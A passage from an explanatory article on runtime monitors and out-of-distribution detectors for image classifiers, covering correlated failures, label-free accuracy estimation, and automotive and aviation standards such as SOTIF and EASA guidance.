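The multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the classifier does. Suppose that a fifth of the classifier's errors have a cause that also defeats the monitor, and the monitor misses 1% of the rest. The rate of undetected errors is then:

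1% × (20% + 80% × 1%) = 0.208%

This is about one in 480, or 21 times the original estimate. Improving the monitor on the other errors would barely reduce the risk, because nearly all of the remainder comes from the shared cause.

Such causes are common when the classifier and monitor use the same features, as with the dog whose features match those of a typical cat. Shared training data can also make both fail. If many training images of one sign have the wrong label, the classifier learns that label and the monitor learns to treat such images as normal.

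Guérin and colleagues provide some evidence on features. They built two monitors for a small CIFAR-10 classifier and tested them on images that included some with altered brightness. One monitor used the classifier's own features, and the other used features from a separately trained autoencoder. The last two columns follow from the formulas above:

| Source of features | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error recall | False alarm rate |
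|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |
| A separate autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |

The first monitor rejected correct and incorrect predictions equally often, so it did no better than rejecting images at random. The second did somewhat better but rejected nearly half of the correct predictions. Part of its advantage probably came from being better at recognizing altered brightness. A test on one small network isn't conclusive, and CANARY did extract a little extra information about errors from a classifier's own features.

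Separate training doesn't make two components independent. In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) studied a simulated car in which either an object detector or an OOD detector can trigger the brakes. They defined risk as the probability of each kind of failure times its severity, which they set at 3 for failing to brake for an obstacle and 1 for braking without one. Adding the OOD detector lowered the risk from 0.634 to 0.210 on images with simulated rain. They report this as a 42.3% reduction, but that is the absolute difference between the two figures, and the relative reduction is 67%.

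Their calculation assumes that the two components give independent results whenever both finish in time, because the OOD detector is a separate network. But both learned from the same simulated clips, which had little or no rain, and both use the same camera. The assumption could bias the result in either direction. Heavy rain makes the object detector miss more and the OOD detector raise more alarms, so multiplying their average failure rates would overstate the risk. But if the object detector misses a pedestrian in clear weather, the OOD detector may raise no alarm because the street resembles its training data, and multiplying the rates would understate the risk.

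The components also shared a processor, so running the monitor left less time for the object detector. With the monitor installed, the best design at four images a second used smaller images for object detection. At five images a second, Yuhas and Easwaran found no workable design. They also assumed that results are independent from one image to the next, which they acknowledge would not hold in a real vehicle.

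### Estimating accuracy from the monitor's alarms

The hourly estimate also needs the classifier's error rate in service, which depends on how often conditions shift. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, estimate it without labels, using the alarms of an OOD detector. Their method follows a binary tree. The first branch separates familiar inputs from OOD ones, and the second separates right predictions from wrong ones. If p is the share of OOD inputs, then:

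accuracy in use = p × accuracy on OOD inputs + (1 − p) × accuracy on familiar inputs

Both accuracies come from labelled images collected beforehand. The alarm rate alone is a poor estimate of p, because the detector misses some OOD inputs and raises false alarms on familiar ones. The method corrects for both:

p = (alarm rate − false alarm rate) / (OOD recall − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector has an OOD recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and it raises an alarm on 24% of recent inputs. Then p, the estimated share of inputs that are out of distribution, is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the researchers' network was 87% accurate with familiar cameras and 31% accurate with unfamiliar ones. If 20% of images come from unfamiliar cameras, its estimated accuracy is 76%, well below the 87% it would score on an ordinary test with familiar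 cameras.

Across five datasets, the estimates were typically wrong by 1 to 10 percentage points. When shifts were common, the method was often far better than assuming that test accuracy still held, but it was usually no better when shifts were rare.

An accuracy estimate that is off by several percentage points is good enough for noticing that a system has deteriorated, but not for estimating risk precisely. If the estimated accuracy is 95% and the true accuracy is 90%, the system makes twice as many errors as expected. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also used the best of six detectors for each dataset, and an operator would have to identify that detector in advance.

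The method rests on several assumptions:

- The detector's OOD recall and false alarm rate stay the same in service.
- The OOD images used for calibration resemble those the system will meet.
- The classifier is about equally accurate on all OOD inputs.
- If the system handles images in batches, each batch is entirely familiar or entirely OOD.

The third assumption failed on images of polyps, which are growths in the bowel. The network succeeded on 71% and 74% of images from two unfamiliar collections but only 33% from another. An operator who calibrated on the 71% collection and then received only images like those in the 33% collection would overestimate accuracy by 38 percentage points, even with a perfect OOD detector. The first assumption is also doubtful because OOD recall varies widely with the type of shift.

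A larger version of the tree adds a branch for whether the detector raises an alarm, and gives each outcome a cost. In the polyp example, which uses illustrative figures, a correct result costs $635 per patient, a missed polyp costs $6,735, and having a clinician intervene every time costs about $1,925. At these costs, relying on the network alone is cheaper than constant intervention only while its error rate is below about 21%. The researchers found that the network alone became more expensive than constant intervention once about 40% of inputs were OOD. When a clinician intervened at each alarm, the system stayed cheaper until about 90% of inputs were OOD.

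### What standards and regulators require

For road vehicles, the older standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. Most classifier errors fall into this second category. As Borg and colleagues describe it, a company analyses the known hazardous scenarios and tests the system on them, then searches for unknown ones and estimates how likely they are. If the remaining risk is too high, the company must change the system and repeat the process.

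SOTIF covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, so a monitor could support a SOTIF safety case and still be easy for an attacker to evade. Under the standard, each company also decides what evidence to collect and argues that it is sufficient. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing guidance on machine learning since 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a non-binding report that EASA wrote with the company Daedalean, calls checking that inputs fit the right distribution "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on new data. In a concept paper of the same year on systems that assist people or work alongside them, EASA set out objectives that applicants can already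 use, but said these were not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026). But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about that domain into evidence about a particular network.

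Formal rules are still in progress. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026. In a 2026 paper for civil aviation authorities, EASA listed robustness testing and performance monitoring among the evidence that a system works safely within its declared domain.

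An OOD detector can help recognize when an aircraft has left that domain, but developers still need labelled data to measure the classifier's error rate inside it.
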